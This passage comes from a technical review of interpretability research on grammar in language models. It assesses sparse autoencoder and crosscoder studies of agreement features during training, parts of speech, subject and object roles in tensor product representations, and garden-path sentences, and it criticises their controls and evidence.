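A feature can separate two sets of sentences by responding to anything that differs between them. In the contrast example, both controls lack the word "but", so a feature for "but" and similar conjunctions would score perfectly without representing the relation between the clauses. The genitive controls are better because one of them, "She is afraid of spiders", keeps "of", but it still lacks a noun followed by "of". Removing a word also shortens the sentence, which gives a feature fewer tokens on which to be active.

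The transitivity examples have a similar problem. "She traveled to the supermarket" contains an intransitive verb and "She drove the car to the supermarket" a transitive one, but the verbs also differ in meaning. A stricter pair would keep the verb the same, as in "She drove to the supermarket" and "She drove the car to the supermarket". Both sentences are grammatical, so minimal pairs are possible for at least some of the phenomena that have none in the study. A similar test for linking verbs would compare "the room is large" with "the room is burning", where "is" only helps form the progressive. Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for controls like these, which vary the grammatical contrast while keeping the vocabulary as similar as possible.

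Some evidence counts against a purely lexical explanation. A feature that responds in both Chinese and English cannot depend only on English spelling, although it could respond to words with the same meaning in both languages. Context also makes a large difference to the simile feature, which had an activation of 3.3 on "like" in a sentence comparing eyes to stars, but only 0.6 in "He looks like his father".

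But the weaker response is also consistent with the feature partly tracking the word "like". The agentive-suffix feature was also weakly active on "newspaper", which ends in "-er" like "teacher" but doesn't name a person who does something. Jing and colleagues regard such weak activations as by-products of earlier processing. When calculating necessity, they left out all activations below one fifth of a feature's maximum, which removes some of the evidence that the feature responds to surface cues.

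Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested how often this kind of selection goes wrong. They selected the features that differed most between texts with and without step-by-step reasoning. They then inserted a few of each feature's typical words into texts without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this was enough to activate 45–90% of the selected features. Jing and colleagues select features by a similar comparison, although these percentages may not apply to grammar.

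Ma and colleagues also explain why SAEs may favour such cues. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a fixed cue word has strength 2 in one direction, while the rest of the phenomenon, which varies from text to text, has strength 0.2 in each of 100 other directions. The two parts have the same total strength, because √(100 × 0.2²) is also 2. If the directions are perpendicular and the SAE's penalty has λ = 1, the best solution subtracts 0.5 from each strength and sets any strength below 0.5 to zero. This leaves the cue with a strength of 1.5 and the other 100 directions with zero. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs, the type that Jing and colleagues used.

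This could explain why metaphor, which has no fixed marker such as "like" or "because", has the lowest tracking score. But transitive and intransitive verbs also lack a fixed marker, and their features scored about 95.

### The published version and later searches

The published version covers morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics, but no longer phonetics and phonology. It includes many more phenomena, with separate lists for English and Chinese. The Chinese list has 46 entries, some of them specific to the language, such as the plural suffix 们 and sentences in which one noun is the object of the first verb and the subject of the second. Many entries belong to more than one level, which makes the levels harder to compare. Resultatives, for example, come under both syntax and semantics. The inclusion of Chinese is unusual, as *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review,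 reports that English dominates research on syntax in language models.

The closest later searches had different aims. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used a treebank of about 252,000 tokens to look for features for nouns, verbs and the other parts of speech in layer 30 of Llama-3-8B. No part of speech corresponded to a single feature. Together, 498 features were enough to identify all the categories with 89% accuracy on a held-out part of the treebank, but many of these features were also active on words of other categories.

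To test whether their classifiers were only memorising words, Bondielli and colleagues gave each word form a random part of speech and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, and they concluded that word identity plays a minor role. However, a classifier that used only the embeddings, which ignore context, also reached 88%. Much of the part-of-speech information in the SAE features may therefore come from the word itself rather than its use in the sentence.

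Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, searched for features that detect ungrammatical sentences across 13 phenomena. They used six models from the GPT-2, Gemma-3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 9 billion parameters. They ablated the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones. Ablating these features should raise the probability of the ungrammatical sentences and barely change that of the grammatical ones.

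In most cases, the ablation affected both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, it raised the log probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23, while ablating random features had almost no effect. Only one phenomenon in one model passed all the tests, and no feature worked across all phenomena. Hardy and Padó conclude that the selected features often reflect general fluency. The same concern applies to Jing and colleagues' minimal pairs, which often compare a grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one.

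*Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) reported a similar result for translation features in Gemma 2 and 3. Twenty-two features passed a strict selection test, but only one had robust effects when the researchers intervened on it.

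## When agreement features appear during training

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) studied checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, whereas the studies covered so far examined fully trained models. They wanted to find out when features for subject–verb agreement appear and what those features replace. They used three open models with about 1 billion parameters each: Pythia-1B and OLMo-1B, which they treated as English models, and BLOOM-1B, which was trained on text in many languages. They concluded that the models first detect particular words and word endings and later develop more abstract grammatical features.

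### Agreement accuracy in Pythia-1B

The English test items come from BLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs. Bayazit and colleagues used 3,577 items of four kinds: one with regular plural subjects, one with irregular plural subjects ("The octopi", followed by "have" or "has"), and two with distractors, such as "The granddaughters of every customer".

After 128 million training tokens, Pythia-1B chose the right verb about half the time, which is chance. By 4 billion tokens, 1.4% of the way through training, its accuracy exceeded 90%. It seems to have learned agreement with irregular plurals by about 1 billion tokens and the harder items with distractors by 4 billion. Accuracy then stayed about the same until training ended at 286 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues therefore studied the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. They chose checkpoints for the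 other two models similarly.

A rise in agreement accuracy shows when a model can express number in its output, but the model may encode number earlier. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Read Out* that a model's predictions pass through the unembedding matrix, which is also still being trained. In Pythia-6.9B, after 512 training steps (about 1 billion tokens), a probe could read the subject's number from the final vector almost perfectly on simple items, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance. They found similar early gaps in Pythia-1B.

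### Why separate SAEs cannot be compared

It is hard to follow a feature through training by training a separate SAE on each checkpoint. The order of features in an SAE is arbitrary, so features have to be matched across checkpoints, and two SAEs can learn different features even from the same model. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. In one comparison, SAEs with 131,000 features trained on an MLP layer of Llama-3-8B shared only 30% of their features. If a plural feature has no counterpart at the next checkpoint, the model may have lost it, or the second SAE may have divided the activations into different features.

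*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Most of the unstable features respond to rare surface forms. These may well include detectors for single word endings, which would make early learning especially hard to follow with separate SAEs.

### One set of features for three checkpoints

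A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. The three checkpoints read the same text, and at each token the crosscoder takes an activation vector x_c from each checkpoint c. It computes a single list of feature activations fᵢ from all three vectors together, then reconstructs each vector with directions specific to that checkpoint:

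x̂_c = b_c + Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢᶜ

Training minimises

Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖vᵢᶜ‖

where vᵢᶜ is the direction of feature i at checkpoint c, and ‖vᵢᶜ‖ is its length. Bayazit and colleagues set λ to 2.

The second term removes a feature from checkpoints where it isn't useful. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a feature has activation 3 on some token and that its directions at three checkpoints have lengths 0, 1 and 1. The penalty is 2 × 3 × (0 + 1 + 1) = 12. Giving the feature a length of 1 at the first checkpoint would raise the penalty to 18, which would lower the total loss only if it reduced the squared error there by more than 6.

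The checkpoints in a crosscoder share the activations fᵢ, so a feature has the same activation on a given token at every checkpoint. If a feature for words ending in "-ists" broadened to cover all plural nouns for people, the crosscoder would show one feature fading and another growing, rather than a single feature changing. Any claim that features become more abstract therefore depends on comparing the labels of different features.

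Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and was trained on 400 million tokens of text similar to the model's training data. It covered only the middle layer (layer 8 of 16 in Pythia and OLMo, layer 12 of 24 in BLOOM). Replacing Pythia's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at the checkpoint after 1 billion training tokens, 0.16 after 4 billion and 0.54 after 286 billion. The loss has less room to rise at early checkpoints because it is already high, but the crosscoder still leaves out more of what the finished model uses than of what the early checkpoints use.

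### The Relative Indirect Effect

The lengths of a feature's directions show where it is present, but not whether it matters for agreement. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated its indirect effect on the choice of verb at each checkpoint, using integrated gradients and zero as the replacement value. The Relative Indirect Effect (RelIE) is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

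In Pythia-1B, feature 14623 ("detects prepositions") has RelIE scores of [0.00, 0.01, 0.99] at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. The last checkpoint accounts for 99% of the summed effect, so the feature's effect there is roughly 100 times its effect at 4 billion tokens. The scores don't measure the size of the effects, because multiplying all three effects by ten would leave the scores unchanged. They also omit the sign, so a feature that makes the wrong verb more likely can have the same scores as one that helps.

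After 4 billion tokens of training, Pythia-1B already chose the right verb more than 90% of the time, but this feature had almost no effect, so the model had learned agreement without it. The feature may be part of a later reorganisation. It resembles the features for prepositions and relative pronouns that Marks and colleagues found in the fully trained Pythia-70M.

However, Marks and colleagues patched between minimal pairs, which excludes features that don't vary with the subject's number. Setting a feature to zero doesn't exclude them, so the preposition feature could score highly in "The granddaughters of every customer" even if it carries no information about number.

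### Checking the scores by ablation

Bayazit and colleagues checked the gradient estimates by ablating the ten features with the largest effects on each kind of BLiMP item, one at a time, at two checkpoints. They ranked the features by how much more each ablation changed the verb preference at the later checkpoint than at the earlier one, then compared this ranking with the ranking by RelIE. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.945 for Pythia and 0.952 for OLMo. Rankings based on the lengths of the directions correlated less closely with the ablation ranking, at 0.787 and 0.843 respectively.

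RelIE is thus a good guide to when a feature matters. The high correlations are expected, since RelIE estimates the same quantity that the ablations measure. The ablations don't test the labels. Because they remove one feature at a time, they also don't show how much of the model's agreement the ten features account for together.

### From "-ists" to prepositions and nominalizations

Bayazit and colleagues labeled the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint. The following examples come from the crosscoder for the Pythia-1B checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

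| Feature | Label | 1B | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4897 | Plural nouns ending in "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| 7489 | The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| 10523 | Plural nouns, mostly for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 8318 | Regular plural nouns | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 6746 | Nominalizations | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 14623 | Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

A comparison of 128 million with 1 billion training tokens reveals an early feature for words ending in "-ese". At 1 billion tokens, the important features respond to word pieces such as "-ists" and "-ans" or to single words such as "man" and "woman". Features for whole groups of plural nouns matter most at 4 billion tokens. At the end of training, the most important features are those for prepositions and nominalizations, which are nouns formed from other words, here from verbs, as "reaction" is from "react".

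Some of these results recur in the separate crosscoders that Bayazit and colleagues trained on pairs of checkpoints. Features for "-ists" and "-ans" appear again at 1 billion tokens, and a feature for various prepositions and similar words is again specific to the checkpoint at 286 billion tokens. The nominalization feature has no counterpart in these crosscoders.

*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed timeline for a smaller model, Pythia-160M. Its crosscoder covers 32 checkpoints and has 98,304 features. For sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", two features for plural nouns appeared first, one of them specialised in subjects. Then came a feature for phrases like "near the desk" and for compound subjects, followed by two that mark the end of such phrases. The last three alternated as the most important feature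 for the task. A few dozen features were enough to disrupt or restore the model's agreement. The study also measured effects using differences between singular and plural sentences, so its result is better evidence that the model learns to recognise plural nouns before it learns to carry their number across a phrase.

### Testing the claim that features grow more abstract

The researchers labeled each feature themselves by reading the training passages that activated it most strongly, without seeing its RelIE scores, and describing what it responded to. They also rated its interpretability and complexity from 0 to 1. The complexity ratings are directly relevant to the claim, but the paper's tables list only the descriptions. The study reports no test of whether a label predicts the feature's activity on new examples.

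The main text shows selected features, and the appendix lists all of them, including those without a label. The counts below are for the crosscoders that cover three checkpoints. BLOOM's counts are based on English and French items.

| Model | Features listed | Without a label | Specific to the last checkpoint | Of these, without a label | Of these, line breaks or punctuation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
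| Pythia-1B | 24 | 4 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| OLMo-1B | 23 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| BLOOM-1B | 20 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The main text illustrates Pythia's last checkpoint with the features for prepositions, nominalizations and multi-word names. Of the other six features, two are for line breaks, two are for names, one is for plural nouns in technical writing, and one has no label. Names and line breaks are not obviously more abstract than plural nouns.

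The order of the labels is also less consistent than the summary suggests. When the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens are compared, a feature for regular plural nouns for groups of people is specific to the earlier one. When those at 4 billion and 286 billion are compared, a feature for both regular and irregular plural nouns is specific to the earlier one, while the later one has a narrower feature for plural nouns in HTML and computer code. OLMo's nominalization feature matters only at 4 billion tokens, the earliest of its three checkpoints, while Pythia's matters mostly at its last checkpoint.

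The step from detecting word pieces to detecting categories may also be smaller than it sounds. Nearly all nouns ending in "-ists" are plurals that refer to people, so a feature that detects them already covers a grammatical and semantic group. The main text describes feature 4897 as a detector for the word piece "-ists", while the appendix describes the same feature in more grammatical terms, as a detector for plural nouns with that ending.

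Ge and colleagues tested whether complex features generally peak later in training by having a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's rating and the time at which it peaked was 0.309. Complex features thus tend to peak later, but complexity accounts for only about 10% of the variation in timing. The sample included features of every kind, so the correlation may differ for grammatical features.

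The evidence supports a shift from a few word-specific detectors at 1 billion tokens to broader noun features at 4 billion, but not a steady increase in abstraction after that. The features keep changing after accuracy levels off. So do the neuron circuits described in a later section, which shrink during training.

### Unlabelled features and the crosscoder's penalty

Of the six BLOOM features specific to the last checkpoint, at 341 billion tokens, five have no label and the sixth detects punctuation and parentheses. The table in the main text omits this group. The unlabeled features could represent something real that people find hard to describe, or the crosscoder may have made them hard to interpret.

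When Lindsey and colleagues compared a model before and after fine-tuning, most of the features exclusive to one version were not immediately interpretable. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues suggest that this happens because a crosscoder with too few features to represent everything favours shared ones. A feature that serves both models incurs twice the penalty but also reduces the error in both, so its net benefit is twice as large. A feature for one model must therefore be active often, on unrelated things, to provide enough benefit to be included. In their experiments, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones. When they reserved some features for shared information and gave those a lower penalty, the exclusive ones became easier to interpret.

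Bayazit and colleagues used the standard penalty for three checkpoints, and the same pressure should apply there. Retraining the BLOOM crosscoder with the modified penalty would show whether the late features become easier to label.

### Features shared across languages in BLOOM

Bayazit and colleagues also conclude that features for single languages merge into cross-lingual ones during BLOOM's training. The best evidence comes from comparing the checkpoints at 550 million and 6 billion tokens. Of the six features specific to the earlier checkpoint, five respond to only one language, such as one for the French conjunction "et". All five labelled features specific to the later checkpoint respond in at least four languages, including one for "who", "that" and their equivalents.

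After 6 billion tokens the pattern is weaker. The feature for relative pronouns in several languages has almost equal scores at 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, so it was already important by 6 billion. A plural-noun feature that responds in six languages, including Arabic and Hindi, matters mainly at 6 billion; its scores at the same three points are 0.83, 0.14 and 0.03. The plural-noun feature is included only in the appendix.

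Bayazit and colleagues listed the ten most influential features for number agreement in each language and counted how many each pair of languages shared. Among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, the overlap fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens and was much higher at 341 billion, although accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints. But it is unclear how much of the late overlap concerns grammar. Seven features specific to the last checkpoint are on both the English and French lists. Two detect punctuation or brackets, and the other five have no label.

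Hindi shares fewer features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones detect punctuation or parentheses. Many of Hindi's own features have clearly grammatical labels, such as the masculine and feminine possessive markers "kā" and "kī" and several verb endings that express aspect. Translators helped with labels in languages that none of the researchers spoke natively, and at least one native speaker checked the results. Bayazit and colleagues suggest that Hindi keeps its own features because its agreement system is more complex, with verbs that sometimes agree with the object. Another possible reason is that Hindi makes up only 2% of BLOOM's training text, compared with 15% for French.

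## Whether subject and object roles appear as features

"Dogs" is plural in every sentence, but "dog" is the subject of "the dog chased the cat" and the object of "the cat chased the dog." These two sentences contain the same words and the same roles, so to tell them apart a model must also represent which word has which role. Researchers call this link binding.

An SAE could represent subject and object roles in two ways. It might have a general "subject" feature, active on any subject noun, or it might have one feature for "dog as subject", another for "cat as subject" and so on. With 10,000 nouns and two roles, the first way would take 10,002 features, one for each noun and one for each role, and the second would take 20,000.

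Whether separate features for nouns and roles are enough to show who did what depends on the token. In "The dog chased the cat", a "dog" feature and a "subject" feature can both be active at "dog", and their shared position links them. At the period, a single vector may have to carry information about both nouns. If the features for "dog", "cat", "subject" and "object" were all active there, they would not show which noun is the subject.

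### Tensor products of words and roles

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models solve this problem with tensor product representations, a scheme that Paul Smolensky developed in the 1980s. Each word (or "filler") has a vector w, each role has a vector r, and the sentence is the sum

T = Σ wᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where w ⊗ r is the table of numbers formed by multiplying every entry of w by every entry of r.

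Suppose dog = (1, 2), cat = (3, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1). With these role vectors, the first column of T is the subject's word vector and the second is the object's. "The dog chased the cat" gives the columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), while "the cat chased the dog" gives (3, 1) and (1, 2). Adding the word vectors without roles would give (4, 3) for both sentences.

Multiplying T by a vector whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role gives the subject. Here that vector is (1, 0), and the result is (1, 2), the vector for "dog". The role vectors in a real model need not be perpendicular for this to work, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others.

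Zhang and McCoy tested the scheme on 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and 5 verbs. They used three embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and three language models with 8 to 20 billion parameters, larger than most models in this report. For the language models, they used the final layer's activation at the period as the sentence's vector. They learned word vectors, role vectors and a linear map from T to the model's vector. The fitted scheme explained 90–94% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors and 64–74% in the language models' vectors.

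Under the scheme, a word in a new role should also follow the same pattern as other words in that role. To check this in the embedding models, Zhang and McCoy fitted the scheme without any sentences that had one of seven nouns (such as "professor") as the subject or one of seven others as the object. It still explained 95% of the variance in the omitted sentences, compared with 97% in new sentences without those combinations. If each word-and-role pair had an unrelated direction, the scheme could not have predicted the omitted pairs.

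### Recovering "actor as subject" with an SAE

Zhang and McCoy trained two kinds of SAE on the same vectors, an ordinary TopK SAE and a supervised one. The supervised SAE had one feature assigned in advance to each of 159 concepts (77 subjects, 77 objects and 5 verbs), and it was penalized during training for failing to identify the three concepts in each sentence.

They scored each feature by the probability that it is more active on a random sentence with its concept than on a random sentence without it, counting ties as half, so chance is 50%. Features in the TopK SAEs have no assigned concept, so each was given the concept it matched best on the training sentences.

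| Model | TopK SAE | Supervised SAE |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT (embedding) | 72.52% | 99.99% |
| EmbeddingGemma (embedding) | 92.63% | 97.26% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B (embedding) | 80.84% | 99.40% |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.11% | 99.78% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 93.97% | 99.85% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97.94% | 99.45% |

A feature that ignores roles altogether would get scores about as high as these. For example, a feature that is equally active whenever a sentence contains "actor", whether as subject or object, is active on every sentence with "actor" as the subject. Of the remaining sentences, only 1 in 77 has "actor" as the object and produces a tie. The feature's score for "actor as subject" is therefore 1 − ½ × 1/77, or 99.35%, which is higher than any of the TopK averages. The supervised SAEs mostly exceed it, but by less than one percentage point.

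The TopK scores are also averages over features, not concepts. They show that a typical feature is related to some word, but some of the 159 concepts may have no good feature. For the language models, the researchers also chose the TopK SAEs with the best feature scores on a validation set.

Their linear probes are better evidence that the vectors contain bindings. On Qwen3-8B, one probe identified the subject correctly in 99.93% of sentences, and another identified the object in 99.87%. A probe that could detect both nouns but not their roles would be right about half the time. The vectors clearly contain role information, but it is uncertain whether TopK features divide it by role. Comparing each feature on "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would answer this directly.

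The experiment could not have found a general "subject" feature. Every sentence in it has exactly one subject and one object, so such a feature would not distinguish one sentence from another. The list of concepts also does not include "subject".

Zhang and McCoy patched activations but did not intervene on the SAE features. They used prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "linguist". Replacement activations calculated from the tensor product scheme gave nearly the same results as those taken from a second run of the model, with a correlation above 0.999 in all three language models. But the prompts in the two runs differed only in the first noun, for example "linguist" and "actor", so exchanging one noun for another could change the answer even if the representation ignored roles. Prompts with the same two nouns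 in opposite roles would be a stricter test.

### Parts of speech in an artificial grammar

Researchers who use artificial languages know every rule behind the text. In *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on three such languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions, and simple subject–verb–object sentences with ten words for each part of speech. The last, which they call "English", has no agreement or relative clauses. Each model produced valid strings more than 99% of the time.

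SAEs on the output of the first layer yielded features that closely followed the grammar. In the English model, the correlation between a feature's activation and its label was 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.932 for conjunctions. In the arithmetic model, one feature was active when exactly one more expression was needed to complete the string (correlation 0.972). The bracket model had features for how many brackets were still open.

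The results depended heavily on how the SAEs were trained. TopK SAEs produced interpretable features much more consistently than SAEs with an L1 penalty. In the simplest setup, the English model generated valid sentences 92% of the time when TopK reconstructions replaced its activations, but only 0.3% with L1 reconstructions. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), which used the same English grammar, found that the parts of speech form clusters in the activations. All but one of the SAE types it compared had features that were active together across different parts of speech.

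Menon and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these features. In their grammar, only a noun can follow an adjective, so increasing the adjective feature should make nouns more likely. They had the model generate text while holding the feature at one of 11 values, ranging from the negative of its observed maximum to that maximum. Neither the mix of parts of speech nor the share of grammatical sentences visibly changed. The other part-of-speech features and the arithmetic feature had no effect either.

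Menon and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards an SAE for reconstructing activations whether or not later layers use the directions it finds. Redundancy may also contribute. Every word in this grammar belongs to only one part of speech, so the second layer could identify an adjective from the word itself even after the general adjective feature has changed.

### Why noun roles need attention

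To encourage features with an effect, Menon and colleagues added a term to the training objective:

‖g(t·u₁ + (1 − t)·u₂) − [t·g(u₁) + (1 − t)·g(u₂)]‖²

Here u₁ and u₂ are the feature activations at two similar tokens in the same string, g is the rest of the computation up to the model's output scores, and t is a random number between 0 and 1. The term is zero if moving a fraction of the way from u₁ to u₂ moves the output the same fraction of the way from g(u₁) to g(u₂).

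With this addition, features for adjectives, verbs and adverbs had the expected effects. For instance, turning up an adjective feature produced more nouns. But the share of grammatical sentences fell sharply as soon as the mix of words changed noticeably.

The new SAEs found no corresponding features for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, probably because what can follow these words depends on context. For example, an adverb or the end of the sentence can follow an object noun but not a subject noun, so the model has to attend to earlier words to tell the two apart. By contrast, adjectives, verbs and adverbs allow the same continuations wherever they occur.

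The added term favours nearly linear effects, which the MLP produces more readily than attention. A further test by Menon and colleagues fits this explanation. They set an adjective feature to its maximum and passed on only the resulting change in the second layer's MLP output. This reproduced nearly the whole effect, while passing on only the change in the attention output reproduced almost none of it.

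Menon and colleagues expected and looked for parts of speech, and their labels did not include subjects or objects, so the missing noun features are not evidence that the model lacks a subject feature. Attention in the first layer could have marked a noun as subject or object before the activations reached the SAE.

### Two readings of "the bill"

Natural sentences can leave a noun's role undecided until a later word. In "After the politician signed the bill", most readers take "the bill" as the object of "signed", but if the next word is "was", "the bill" is the subject of a new clause. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) used such sentences, known as garden-path sentences, to compare features for the two roles while keeping the noun the same.

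| Beginning | Sign of the object reading | Sign of the subject reading | Pythia-70M prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | comma | was | object |
| The guitarist knew the song | period | was | subject |

There were 24 beginnings of each type. The researchers first checked that Pythia-70M's predictions respond to the structure. For example, they replaced "signed" with "rejected", which requires an object, or with "arrived", which cannot take one. The model's probabilities shifted in the right direction each time, although after "arrived" they only shifted enough to make the two readings about equally likely.

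They then used integrated gradients to find the features with the largest effects in SAEs from Marks and colleagues. The circuit for the "politician" type has 65 features and the one for the "guitarist" type has 155. Most of these features are word detectors in the embeddings and first two layers, including one for "the" that has no obvious connection with either reading.

Some features in the upper layers respond to nouns in particular grammatical roles. Feature 8505 in layer 4 responds mainly to object nouns and nouns after prepositions, such as "hotel" in "left the hotel". Feature 835 in layer 3 responds to the subjects of embedded clauses, such as "complaint" in "determine if a complaint has merit". Both respond to a range of nouns, rather than to one word in one role, such as "actor" as a subject. They don't quite match the standard categories of subject and object, because the object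 feature covers roughly the positions where English uses "him" instead of "he", and the subject feature covers only subjects of embedded clauses. Another feature, 14907 in layer 4, marks places where a subordinate clause could end.

### Changing the role of a noun

To test these labels, Hanna and Mueller tried to reverse Pythia-70M's preferred reading of a sentence. For "After the politician signed the bill", they set the subject features to 2.0 and the object features to 0 at "bill". They also moved the end of the clause by setting the clause-end features to 2.0 at "signed" and 0 at "bill". The model then preferred "was" to a comma. For "The guitarist knew the song", they made the opposite changes at "song" and switched off features for verbs that introduce a clause. The model then preferred a period. Setting the same number of random features had no effect. The same interventions worked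 on a larger benchmark with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

These tests changed clause features together with role features, so they don't show how much the subject and object features contribute by themselves. For the "politician" type, however, the replication on Gemma-2-2B changed only the subject and object features at the final noun, and this was enough to make "was" more likely than the comma.

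Gemma's result for the "guitarist" type is less convincing. The probability of a period rose from 0.000005 to 0.004, while that of "was" fell to about one in a billion. The period is now more likely than "was", but both are so unlikely that the model probably now predicts some other continuation.

Even in Pythia-70M, the features cover only part of the mechanism. The "guitarist" circuit has a faithfulness of 0.20. The "politician" circuit has a faithfulness of 3.48, so its preference, measured relative to the fully ablated model, is more than three times that of the whole model. Hanna and Mueller think the "politician" circuit is missing important features that favour the object reading. Reaching a faithfulness near 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M and thousands in Gemma-2-2B.

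Features for both readings were active on the ambiguous sentences, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41. Hanna and Mueller conclude that the model represents both possibilities at once. The conclusion would be stronger if they had also reported activations on unambiguous sentences, because an object feature might be weakly active on any noun after a verb. They also trained probes to read the grammatical relation between the verb and the noun. The probes gave some probability to both readings of the ambiguous sentences, but they did the same on most of the unambiguous ones.

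In a further experiment, Gemma-2-2B answered yes-or-no questions about completed sentences. After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the correct answer to "Did the boy feed the chicken?" is no. The model answered 83% of these questions correctly for the "guitarist" type and 71% for the "politician" type. Yet the features with the largest effects on its answers hardly overlapped with those it had used to predict the next word, and changing the subject and object features made little difference to the answers. Many of the important features simply promoted "Yes" or "No". The role features thus affect next-word prediction, but there is little evidence that the model uses them later to answer questions about who did what.

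### Missing objects and attention heads

Published SAE work on subject and object roles is sparse, and no SAE study of filler–gap constructions seems to have appeared yet. In one such construction, "I wonder what the lion ate", the filler "what" is the object of "ate" but stands at the front of its clause, leaving a gap after the verb. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) instead used distributed alignment search, which learns a direction from labelled pairs of sentences. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), this method did best in an earlier comparison of intervention methods on grammatical tasks in Pythia models.

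If b and s are the activations on two sentences and a is the learned direction, taken to have length 1, the intervention replaces b with

b + (s · a − b · a) a

which copies the value along a from the second sentence and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. For example, copying it from "I know who the man liked" into "I know that the man liked" should make the model expect the sentence to end instead of expecting an object such as "him".

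Boguraev and colleagues tested seven constructions, including questions and relative clauses, in Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Directions learned on some constructions often worked on others but transferred much less to two control tasks, including subject–verb agreement. Transfer was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy ("who" or "what") and did not seem to extend across clause boundaries. The models therefore share some information about missing objects across constructions. But a direction for "this verb's object has already appeared" doesn't identify which noun is the object, so it still isn't a binding between noun and role.

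Attention may connect participants to their roles in an event. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studied agents, which perform an action, and patients, which undergo it. In a passive sentence such as "the cat was chased by the dog", the subject is the patient. In four language models, the similarity between two sentences' representations reflected their syntax, but not whether they had the same agent and patient. Denning and colleagues found little information about these roles in any subset of hidden units, but some attention heads captured them reliably regardless of syntax. Zhang and McCoy's near-perfect probe results are compatible with this, since all their probe sentences were active and had the same structure.

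The evidence for general role features is strongest at the noun, where Hanna and Mueller changed a model's reading of a sentence by altering these features. This evidence comes from two small models, and the features only approximately match "subject" and "object". The vector at the end of a sentence contains word-and-role combinations, but Zhang and McCoy's scores don't establish that an unsupervised SAE separates them into features. These findings fit together if attention carries the role from each noun to later tokens and combines it with the word there, but none of the studies tested that step. One test would be to alter the subject and object features at "actor" and check whether a probe at the period then identifies a different subject.

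## Agreement traced in neurons instead of learned features

In Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed far more neurons than SAE features to account for agreement. This contrast is one of the main reasons for using SAEs to look for grammatical concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the contrast depends on which of the model's activations are counted as neurons. They traced agreement in Llama-3.1-8B and found neuron circuits about as small as circuits of SAE features.

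### Activations inside the MLP and its output

An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix and applies a nonlinear function to produce a list of activations, h. It then multiplies h by a second matrix and adds the result, the MLP output, to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, h has 14,336 coordinates and the output has 4,096. Arora and colleagues treated the coordinates of h as neurons, while earlier comparisons with SAEs mostly used the coordinates of the output.

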